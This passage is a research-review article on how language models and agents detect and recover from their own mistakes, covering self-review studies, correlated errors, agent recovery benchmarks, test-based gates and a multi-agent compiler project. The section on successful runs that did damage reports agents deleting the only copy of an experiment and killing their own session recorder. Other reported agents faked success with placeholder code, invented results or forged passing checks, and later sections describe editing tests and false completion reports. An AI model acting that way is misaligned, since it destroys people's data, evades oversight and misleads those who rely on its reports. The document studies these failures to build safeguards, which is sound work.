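Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, updating a model's parameters based on scores for the outcomes of its own attempts. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) describe several of these methods in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. The best-known early one is SCoRe (2024), which applies reinforcement learning over several turns so that training covers revisions as well as first answers. S²R (2025) has separate roles for verifying and correcting an answer, and trains them in two stages. ReVISE (2025) trains a model to verify its own answers. According to Petrova and Vejsiu, the ReVISE work also found conditions in which refining an answer made it worse.

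Tsui notes that training that rewards only the final result encourages a model to try different paths, including ones where it makes an error and then corrects it. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models are an example. Two smaller models trained on reasoning examples that contain corrections had blind spots 84.1% smaller, on average, than the models they were compared with.

The reward in this kind of training usually depends on known answers. This is less of a problem than using known answers to decide when to stop during a run, because the trained model can revise its work on a new question that nobody has answered. Its corrections can count as internal, although they depend on the people who supplied the training problems. Mathematics and programming have many problems whose answers a program can check, but it is harder to write a reward for choosing the right revenue table in a quarterly report.

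### Reviewing in a fresh session

If models overlook errors because the errors are in their own output, it might help to have the same model review the work in a new session, where it would see the work as someone else's. Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Cross-Context Review*.

The test used 30 pieces of work, in equal numbers of Python programs, technical documents and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a date calculator that treated Saturdays as business days. Song compared four kinds of review:

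- one review in the session that produced the work
- a second review in that session, with the first one visible
- a review in a fresh session that also received the original instructions
- a review in a fresh session that received only the finished work

| Review | Share of findings that were real errors | Share of planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
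| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with instructions | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score, which is high only when both are high. The fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004), but the small difference between the fresh session and a single review in the same session could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.26).

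Song's first version claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. While reusing the records later, Song found that one run of the same-session review was suspect because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song published a correction reporting that, without that run, the fresh session's advantages over a single review and the review with instructions were no longer significant.

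Language also complicates the comparison, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh-session reviews were in English. Using English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring program compared the reviews' wording with a Korean list of errors, so it may have missed some correct findings in English. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Even the best review found fewer than three in ten of the planted errors, and about seven in ten of its findings did not match any planted error. The scoring program may explain part of this, but an agent that acted on every finding would risk spoiling a lot of good work.

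Song also used fresh sessions to review the paper. The first found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that didn't match the results. A later session found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names, which the first had missed. The first published version still attributed figures to Tsui's work that Song could not find there when checking the citations against their sources. A fresh session gives the model a different view of the work, but no evidence that isn't already in it.

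### Mistakes that author and reviewer share

Suppose that 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong. A reviewer that misses 20% of errors, repairs the rest and spoils nothing leaves 2% of the outputs wrong. A reviewer that misses 64.5% leaves 6.45% wrong. (The second figure borrows Tsui's number only as an illustration, since a blind spot is not a miss rate.)

The calculation is correct only if the miss rate applies to the errors that this author makes. A team that plants a variety of errors and finds that the reviewer misses 20% of them may see a higher miss rate in use if the reviewer is the same model as the author, or a similar one. A confusing sentence in the instructions is likely to mislead both author and reviewer, and the reviewer will then approve many of the errors that the author is most likely to make.

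Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will very rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

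Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random tests. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But on 1,255 tests at least two versions failed, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight of the 27 failed.

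The programmers made some of the same mistakes even though they had no contact with each other. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle they form, which is zero or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined occurred in programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one of them does not explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same error. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce such faults. Opening a fresh session with the same model is arguably a minor difference too.

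*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. In a million random tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times. About 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

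Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. If the failures had been independent, an average group would have failed less than once in a million tests. A second opinion can therefore help even when mistakes overlap, but far less than multiplying the error rates would suggest.

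Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote fell short even though at least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

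Using a different or better model as the reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

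The overlap varies a lot from pair to pair, however. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had models answer a set of difficult science questions several times, then compared the answers of four pairs of models. When at least one of the two answers being compared was wrong, both models had given the same wrong answer in 2.1% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the pair. A developer who wants a second model to review an agent's work should therefore measure the overlap for that pair, preferably on errors the agent has made.

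## How often agents recover from mistakes during real tasks

An agent doing a task can see the results of its actions, such as a command returning an error or text appearing in the wrong box, while a model reviewing its own answer has only its own text. In autumn 2026, two research teams published studies in which they marked the errors in complete agent runs and tracked what happened next. In one dataset, the agents recovered from about half of their errors without help. In the other, fewer than a third of runs succeeded after a first mistake. These rates aren't directly comparable because the first counts errors and the second counts runs. In both datasets, agents often got past errors that they gave no sign of noticing.

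### Errors on desktops and websites

In the ReInBench dataset, agents resolved 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) on their own. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) built the dataset for *When to Intervene?* from 1,259 existing trajectories. In 986 of them, agents worked in a browser and in desktop applications such as spreadsheet editors. In the other 273, an agent running on GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites.

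For each error, the annotators recorded when it began, when the agent recognised it and when the agent recovered. In one run, an agent searching for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopened the airline's site and resumed the search. The annotators also wrote down what had to be visible on screen or in the tool's response for the error to count as resolved. Several failed attempts at a fix count as one error, and an error that comes back after a successful fix counts as a new one.

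Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, annotated the trajectories independently. Three researchers then checked every annotation. Where the models' labels differed, the researchers reread the whole trajectory and decided on the labels together. The researchers could see the models' labels while checking, which may have made them more likely to agree with them, and errors that both models missed are probably absent from the dataset.

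In 553 of the 725 recoveries, the agent either wrote that something was wrong or took an action clearly aimed at fixing it. In the other 172 it did neither. Duan and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that has already established which of two products fits the budget but keeps switching between their pages. It eventually ends the loop by picking the right product, without diagnosing the problem. These 172 cases are hard to count as self-correction because, although no person helped, nothing in the trajectory shows the agent detecting the error or confirming that it was gone. The agent may still have noticed the error, since a trajectory contains only what the model wrote and did.

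Recovery rates varied a good deal between models.

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 (45.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 (65.9%) |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 (60.9%) |
| GPT-5, websites | 273 | 201 | 66 (32.8%) |

All four models are older than today's best, so the rates are probably out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and resolved a larger share of them. The gap in the share resolved was about as wide on tasks where all three desktop models made errors (64.4% against 43.8%), so easier tasks don't explain it. In Li's experiment on school mathematics, the strongest model repaired the smallest share of its errors, but the models there got no new information before trying again.

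The reason GPT-5 did worse on websites is less clear. No other model attempted those tasks, and the web trajectories came without screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence that an error had been fixed.

When agents recovered from an error, they took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites. They typically recognized the error about one step after making it, but the time they then took to repair it varied more. The slowest recovery took 78 steps. These times cover only the errors that agents resolved, so an operator can't use them to decide how long to wait. If an error remains after five steps, the agent may still be on its way to fixing it or may never fix it.

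After resolving one error, agents resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Some types of error may also be easier to resolve. The same-type figure includes a later error only if the agent has already resolved one of that type, so it is weighted towards types that the agent can handle.

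Agents that resolved only some of their errors completed the task about as often as agents that resolved none. Among 727 runs with at least one error, the agent completed the task in 60.0% of runs where it resolved every error, 20.6% where it resolved none, and 18.0% where it resolved only some. One remaining error can be enough to make a task fail. However, a run needs at least two errors to be counted as partly resolved, and runs with several errors probably involve harder tasks, so the groups aren't quite comparable.

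### Whether to wait or intervene

If agents fix half of their errors within a few steps, an operator who intervenes at every error will often interrupt a recovery. Duan and colleagues therefore built ReCoF, a method that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will fix it.

ReCoF receives the task and up to five of the latest steps, with the agent's reasoning, its actions and any screenshots. Several small classifiers, trained on past errors with known outcomes, each estimate the chance that the error will stay unresolved. Separately, GLM-5.3-Flash reads the same steps and gives a yes-or-no verdict. A final formula combines them, and the weight it gives to each classifier depends on the verdict:

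weight = *u* + *v* if the verdict is "will stay unresolved", and *u* − *v* if it is "will recover".

The method learns *u* and *v* for each classifier from past outcomes, so the same estimate can count for more when the language model agrees with it.

The reported percentages imply that the test set had 63 errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, of which 23 stayed unresolved. ReCoF caught about 15 of those 23 and raised six or seven false alarms. The language model's verdict alone caught 13 and raised five false alarms, so the classifiers added little. They helped more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where ReCoF caught about 40 of 53 unresolved errors and the language model's verdict alone caught 30.

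An operator could not yet rely on ReCoF to supervise a live agent. Duan and colleagues told it which step contained the error, but in practice something else would have to detect that step. They also only made predictions and never intervened, so it is unknown whether intervening at the flagged errors would have helped the agent complete the task.

### What happens after a first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 trajectories. In 1,851 of them the agent worked in a Linux terminal, in 565 it fixed problems in software projects, and in 102 it analysed biological data. The terminal and software runs used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which are also well behind today's best. The team selected 1,423 of the trajectories for a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

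A step counted as a mistake only if it met three conditions. It had to commit the agent to something, so reading a file didn't count. It had to be wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it had to lead away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two on the step was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

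A language model sorted 6,967 mistakes into 78 types. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes. An agent that chooses the wrong approach may then issue a series of failing commands, which are the most visible part of the problem.

After a first mistake, 30.5% of runs still succeeded. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its later reasoning. Agents that did notice usually did so because an error message had appeared. They caught a mistake without any visible sign of failure in only about one run in seven.

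Mistakes also came in clusters. In the software runs, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, about 14 times as many. In the terminal runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%, about 11 times as many. Differences between runs probably explain part of this. A hopeless run contributes many wrong steps in a row and an easy run contributes almost none, so pooling them gives a high ratio even if no mistake causes the next. But other evidence suggests that errors do spread. The language model classed 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as new, compared with 39% in the last third, when more followed from earlier mistakes.

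About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct, so an operator who read only that step would often see nothing wrong.

Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery, detection and the contrasts between kinds of task "directional" because they rest on smaller samples. The preprint still marks some analyses as pending. Language models, not people, judged whether an agent had noticed its mistake.

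### Why the recovery rates are not comparable

ReInBench counts errors that the agent cleared, while Rahman and colleagues count runs that ended in success, so comparing 52% with 30.5% doesn't show that desktop agents recover better than terminal agents.

Suppose the agent writing the quarterly report opens last year's ledger, notices, and opens the right one. It then mistakenly copies revenue from the bookings table and delivers the report without correcting the error. ReInBench would record two errors and one recovery. Rahman and colleagues would record the run as failing to recover from its first mistake, even though the agent fixed that mistake within a step or two. Conversely, they would count a run as a recovery if the agent wrote a faulty script, left it in place and completed the task by another route.

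Other papers count recoveries differently. *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in video games, gives the agent ten decisions to recover from its first error. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a language model to check whether Qwen3-8B, a small model, later repaired each of its wrong steps on tasks that require several rounds of tool use.

| Source | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | The agent clears the error before the run ends | 51.7% of errors |
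| Rahman and colleagues | The run completes the task despite a mistake | 30.5% of runs with a first mistake |
| *GTAGym* | The agent recovers within ten decisions | 31.7% of first errors |
| *ReflectPO* | The agent repairs the wrong step later on | 18.7% of wrong steps |
| *ReflectPO* | The agent repairs every wrong step in the run | 14.2% of runs with errors |

The second and third rates are close by coincidence. An agent could recover within ten decisions and still fail its task, or take fifty decisions to recover and then complete it.

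### The environment as the source of recovery

Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet 72% of the runs with a mistake still succeeded. Agents working in the terminal (labeled "computer use" in the study) usually noticed that something was wrong, but only 19% of their runs with a mistake succeeded.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A coding agent that has misunderstood a function can edit the wrong line, run the project's tests and get a traceback, a printout of where the program failed. It then changes the code and the tests pass. The agent may never write that its original idea was wrong, because the tests revealed the error and confirmed the repair. An agent configuring a server in a terminal may see clearly that its approach isn't working, but it often has no comparable test to show when a new approach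 has succeeded.

Within each kind of work, agents that noticed their mistakes recovered hardly more often than those that didn't, so noticing doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed, and terminal agents recovered 18% of the time if they had and 16% if they hadn't. (These rates don't quite match the 72% and 19% above, perhaps because some trajectories contain no reasoning to judge.) Pooling all the runs would make noticing look harmful, because most of the agents that noticed were working in the terminal, where recovery was rare either way.

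The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't remove feedback to test it. Mistakes in terminal tasks may be harder to recover from, and terminals also print plenty of error messages. The Reflexion experiment on hard Rust problems provides better evidence, because removing the tests lowered the agent's score. Developers can also build such checks into an agent's work, as the next section describes.

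Newer models also seem to have more difficulty repairing errors than noticing them. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six agents on tasks spanning several desktop applications. The agents included ones based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. The researchers replayed each run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the decisive error, then let the same agent continue without telling it that anything was wrong.

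Claude Opus 4.8 recognised the most errors, 44.0% at its best restart point. GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks, 25.5% at its best restart point, with three tries at each. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent had recognised the error and 12.2% when it hadn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the affected files unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. All the restart points came from runs that had already failed, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models recover from errors in general.

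The same study found that some errors produce little feedback. For example, choosing records from the wrong year raises no error message. The median error took 17 steps to become evident, and 60% of the errors that became evident did so only at the final step. ReInBench's median recovery time of two steps is consistent with this because it excludes errors that agents never resolved.

Training helped agents notice errors more than it helped them finish tasks. Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 runs that began with a real failure and ended in a verified recovery. When the model was tested on its own failures, its average recognition rate rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, but its best completion rate rose only from 1.2% to 4.7%. It still completed no tasks at 20 or more steps after the error.

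### Successful runs that did damage

Counting every successful run as a recovery can be misleading, because an agent may take unsafe actions in a run that passes. Rahman and colleagues also searched the trajectories for such actions, including the trajectories of runs that had passed. Their main judge, a language model, found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent hadn't acknowledged any risk.

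In one run, an agent had to build a software project and ran out of disk space. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build succeeded and the run passed. Another agent killed the process recording its own session, and its run also passed.

Of the more than one thousand runs that passed, only 3 to 14, depending on the judge, did so after an irreversible, destructive action. Such cases are hard to find. A keyword search would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions, and the annotators had marked 54% of them as correct steps, since deleting files to free up space does move the task forward.

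Some agents faked success by writing placeholder code instead of a solution, making up a result they should have calculated, or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended scientific tasks, where no automatic check could expose it. If an agent fakes a result after a mistake and the fake passes, the run counts as a recovery even though the agent didn't correct the mistake.

### Locating the mistake

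An agent's harness could use a second model to find the mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges, giving each a complete trajectory and asking for the first wrong step. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, identifying that step in 26.8% of failed runs, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal runs, at 32.3%. Their answers were often close, with GPT-5.5 coming within three steps about half the time.

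Early mistakes seem to be especially hard to find. *TrajAudit* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed coding runs, located 19% to 26% of the errors that occurred in the first fifth of a run and 54% to 57% of those around the middle. An early error has little correct work before it to compare it with.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges are much better at detecting whether a run failed than where it failed. The best F1 scores for detecting failure were 69.9% on software runs and 88.2% on terminal runs, slightly above the 67.5% and 85.7% that a judge would get by calling every run a failure. This baseline is high because about half of the software runs and three-quarters of the terminal runs in the benchmark had failed. Five of the six judges scored below the baseline on software runs.

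There is also some doubt about how much the first mistake matters. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured what each step cost by experiment. They took failed runs by a coding agent, restored the exact state after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of these continuations that succeed estimates

*V*(*t*) = the probability of success from step *t* with the remaining budget of steps.

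The drop in the agent's chance of success at step *t* is *V*(*t* − 1) − *V*(*t*). In a failed run, *V* starts at the agent's normal success rate for the task and ends at zero, so the drops across all steps add up to that starting rate. In one run, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and the number of successful continuations fell from 9 in 32 to none.

Four judges, including GPT-6 Astra, then looked for the first mistake using the instructions from TRAVERSE. At 66% of the steps they picked, the chance of success didn't drop. In most of the failures, it fell gradually over many steps rather than in one decisive step. The largest drop usually came before the agent had edited anything, often at a step where it was only reading.

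Some of the recoveries that Rahman and colleagues counted may therefore have followed mistakes that had little or no effect on the agent's work. The evidence is indirect, because people marked the mistakes in TRAVERSE, while most of the labels that Shen and colleagues tested came from models. Their one human annotator did only somewhat better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested.

The difference matters when a harness restarts an agent after a mistake. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting at the points their measurements indicated would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting where a judge identified the first mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the newest judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. The measurements took about 331 continuations per failed run, so they are useful for research, but a harness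 could not make them during a task.

### Choosing among finished runs

Rahman and colleagues also trained a small judge model, Scout, which has 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 of the labelled trajectories. Most steps in a trajectory are correct, so a model can look accurate by approving everything. To prevent this, they set the training reward for a failed run to the share of correct steps that Scout approved multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it caught, so approving every step earned zero. They report that Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger judges, and that it could still locate them in the biology tasks, a kind of work that was not in its training data.

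They then used Scout to choose among finished runs of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each task had five attempts on average, and Scout picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. Its picks had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of seven or eight tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, reached 84.3%. On software tasks, Scout reached 78.0%, only slightly better than the 76.8% of the best single agent in the comparison.

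This result is useful, but no agent corrected a mistake. Scout only avoided choosing the failed attempts. It scored each run by the probability that the whole run was correct, so it did not directly use its ability to locate mistakes.

If attempts succeed independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 97%. A selector that always picks a successful attempt when there is one could therefore nearly double the success rate of an agent that never fixes an error. If all five attempts fail, perhaps because the agent misreads the instructions every time, the selector has no successful attempt to pick.

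Choosing the best of several runs also requires starting each one from a clean copy of the environment and discarding the rejected ones. This is easy with a software project, but it doesn't work for an agent that sends emails or places orders, because the rejected runs would already have sent emails and placed orders.

To demonstrate repair within a run, researchers would have to flag a mistake while the agent is still working, then show that the agent fixes it and finishes the task. Rahman and colleagues propose using a verifier such as Scout to flag mistakes during a run, but in their experiments they only used it to choose among runs that had already ended.

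## Coding agents whose work must pass a check

In programming, a check can flag a mistake while the agent is still working, which is probably why the software agents in Rahman and colleagues' study recovered so often. But faults in a check also affect the work of an agent that relies on it, so it matters who wrote the check, what it covers and which version of the program it ran on.

### From failed test to repair

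Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, give the example of a function that encrypts a word by moving each letter along the alphabet. The right shift is four places, so "hi" should become "lm", but the agent's version moves each letter 12 places. The correction then goes like this:

1. The agent writes the function.
2. The harness runs a test that encrypts "hi" and compares the result with "lm".
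3. The test fails, and the harness sends the agent a message: expected "lm", got "tu".
4. The agent works out that the shift is wrong and changes 12 to 4.
5. The harness runs the test again, and it passes.

The test does the same jobs as the ledger script in the quarterly report example, and the agent repairs the program. The loop repeats until the program passes or the harness reaches its limit on attempts.

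The test should exist before the fix, and the harness should run it on the broken program first. A test that fails on the broken version and passes on the repaired one detects that fault. If the agent writes the test after the fix, the test may only record what the program now does. For example, an agent that believes the shift should be 12 would write a test that expects "tu", and the test would pass. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) also warns that an agent's own test may share the agent's blind spots. Reflexion had a similar problem on MBPP, where it accepted wrong programs because they passed tests the model had written.

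A test may be irrelevant to the fault even if the agent did not write it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of how coding agents end their runs, ignores tests the agent wrote and requires a successful run of the others, but cautions that a successful run does not show that those tests expose the fault.

The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the test. Otherwise it could pass by changing the expected answer from "lm" to "tu", or by deleting the test. *Assay* (2026), a system for checking AI-written software, guards against deletion by rejecting evidence if fewer tests ran than before, unless a person has approved the change.

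*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) distinguishes hard evidence from soft evidence. Soft evidence depends on the model having written something true, such as an agent's report that all tests pass. If the harness reruns the tests itself, the result is hard evidence, because nobody has to trust the agent's report.

### Test results that no longer apply

A test result describes the program as it was when the test ran. In Gao and colleagues' example, an agent corrects a shift from 12 to 4, but the harness then presents the old failure message as if it described the corrected program. The agent tries to fix the reported fault and changes the shift back to 12.

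Gao and colleagues took 27 programming tasks and chose one correct program for each. They gave the program and a test report to Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, which could revise the program or return it unchanged. The model had five tries at each task, or 135 attempts. When the report described the current program, the model broke it 4 times. When the report came from an earlier, wrong version, the model broke the program 34 times.

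Repeated revision also broke correct programs when the reports were current. In another experiment, a smaller model had to revise each program three times, regardless of the test results. The reported percentages imply that 123 of 150 programs were correct after the first revision and 101 after the second, although 127 had been correct at some point. A harness can limit this damage by saving the last version that passed and stopping when the tests pass.

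Gao and colleagues tried a guard along these lines. It rejected test reports from older versions of the program, accepted an edit only if the program passed an extra set of tests, and kept the last good version. In a trial of 540 runs, half of them guarded, the guard prevented all the observed damage to correct programs. But it also reduced the number of wrong programs the models repaired, and it failed the overall standard the researchers had set in advance. The trial used small models, mostly on single functions. A stronger agent might notice that an old failure message doesn't match the current program.

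### Proof-or-Stop

An agent working on a larger project has more opportunities to rely on old evidence. It may run the tests, make several more edits and then report that the work is tested. If those edits broke something, the agent may also make a false completion, which is a report that a task is done when it isn't.

In *Proof-or-Stop*, Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) propose treating words such as "tested", "reviewed" and "done" as claims. A task can move to its next stage only if the agent presents evidence that is fresh, applies to the current code, and can be checked mechanically. Without such evidence, the agent must repair the work, make a weaker claim, or stop. The project page lists the stages as plan, execute, review, reflect and done.

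Suppose the agent corrects the encryption function. The harness runs the tests and saves a receipt with the result and a fingerprint of the code, a short string that changes whenever the code does. The agent then renames a variable and asks for the function to be recorded as tested. The gate recalculates the fingerprint and rejects the request because the fingerprint no longer matches the receipt. This version of the code is untested, even though renaming a variable is usually harmless. The agent runs the tests again, they pass, and the gate accepts the new receipt. If the agent had missed one use of the old name, the second test run would have failed.

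"Proof" here means evidence that meets the gate's conditions, which doesn't guarantee that the program is correct. *Assay* has a similar gate and reports the same limit, since a reviewer can accept a weak set of tests, and an agent that can read the signing key can forge the records.

Huang, Hsia and colleagues tested the method in an experiment with 9,240 cells, each presumably one run of a task under one set of conditions. They counted how often the loop "amplified" a program that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, apparently by carrying it forward as good work. They compared three ways of controlling the loop, each on 1,800 cells with injected faults.

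| Control | Cells with amplified errors | Share of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop with a computing budget | 31 | 1.7% |
| Loop with a reviewer | 14 | 0.8% |
| Loop with review as an enforced gate | 2 | 0.1% |

An advisory reviewer can point out a fault, but the loop can continue anyway. An enforced gate stops the task from advancing until the review meets the gate's conditions. The gate used almost the same number of tokens as the advisory reviewer, so extra computation probably doesn't explain its better result. Huang, Hsia and colleagues attribute the gain to enforcing the review. That seems right for the final drop, from 14 cases to 2, but having a reviewer at all accounts for the larger drop, from 31 to 14.

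*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to human reviewers. A reviewer who can't see the relevant evidence or can't stop the action adds a name to the decision but doesn't make it safer. To find out whether a gate works, developers have to check that a rejection changes what happens next.

The drop from 31 cases to 2 is a reduction of 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 2.5. This is promising, but the experiment used only 24 tasks and one family of models, so a few tasks could account for much of the difference between the advisory reviewer and the gate. The paper is a preprint. Its abstract describes the software as open-source, but in August 2026 the project page still listed the code as awaiting release, and other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment until the code is public.

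Huang, Hsia and colleagues also used the method on their own project. Over 565 units of planned work, reviews produced 1,007 findings, of which the team resolved 94.8%. In one subset, independent review raised 93% of the findings while the author's own tests were passing. This suggests that the tests missed a lot, though the team had no comparison project without the gate. The method also produced no false completions in ten test scenarios, but that is too few to reliably estimate how often false completions would occur in use.

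### What a strict gate costs

A gate that rejected everything would prevent every false completion, but the agent would never finish anything. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a strict gate came close to rejecting everything.

LoopSkill assigns separate roles to a coordinator, a worker and a reviewer. Only one component can change the project's official record, and it accepts a report only if the report's identifiers match the current task, code version and stage of work. If a response goes missing, the system looks for the original before it repeats any work, because sending the task again might create two competing versions. To close a task, LoopSkill also requires independent confirmation that the process that wakes the agents has paused.

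The experiment used 20 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source projects, and allowed 30 minutes for each. An ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20. An agent with an independent reviewer solved 11 of the 19 that the researchers could score, and LoopSkill solved 7 of 19. None of LoopSkill's 19 runs reached the official end of the process, although seven had produced a correct program.

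LoopSkill and the agent with a reviewer were both scored on 18 bugs. They had the same result on 14, and only the agent with a reviewer solved the other four. A difference that small could be due to chance (*p* = 0.125). The researchers planned 140 runs but stopped at 60 after seeing early results, so they call the study exploratory. With more time, LoopSkill might have finished more of the work.

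Zhao, Liu and colleagues suggest using ordinary software, rather than the language model, to format reports. The model has to spend time getting the format exactly right, and a small mistake can block a correct repair. Software could reliably fill in version numbers and identifiers, leaving the model to work on the bug. Proof-or-Stop's gate shows that strict checks needn't add much overhead, at least compared with a loop that already has a reviewer.

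### A C compiler from sixteen agents

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used tests to guide a much larger project, in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. According to *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, and the project cost just under $20,000.

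In this simple harness, each agent ran in its own container with its own copy of the code. It chose a task and claimed it by writing a small file, so no other agent would take the same one. When it finished, it merged its changes into the shared code, and the harness started a new session. No agent coordinated the others, and the loop had no stopping point.

While the compiler still failed hundreds of separate tests, each agent could choose a different one to fix. The compiler eventually passed 99% of the tests in most suites, including the "torture" tests, a set of difficult C programs used to test GCC, a widely used compiler. The agents then moved on to compiling real open-source projects.

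The 16 agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Because the kernel was effectively one enormous test, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. They could tell from the failure that something was wrong, but it gave them little help in finding the cause.

Carlini solved this by using GCC for comparison. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again to narrow down where the fault was. Each agent could then look for a different bug in a different group of files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the project also needed a method for finding those pairs.

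Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback. He looked for good test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When the agents began breaking old features as they added new ones, he built an automatic system that checked each change against existing work. He also shortened the test output because long output filled the models' context. The agents would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so it could detect when it had broken something, and different agents' samples covered different files.

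This correction is hard to classify as either internal or operator-dependent. The agents fixed individual bugs without Carlini pointing them out, so that part was internal. But over the two weeks, Carlini noticed that they kept breaking old features or duplicating each other's work, and he changed the system in response. If the tests had been finished before the agents started, this would count as design-time dependence, but Carlini was still designing them while the agents worked.

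Progress slowed near the end as new features and bug fixes frequently broke existing features, and Carlini could not fully overcome the remaining limitations. For example, starting Linux on an ordinary PC required 16-bit code that fit within 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so it used GCC for that step. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable. The programs it compiled also ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off.

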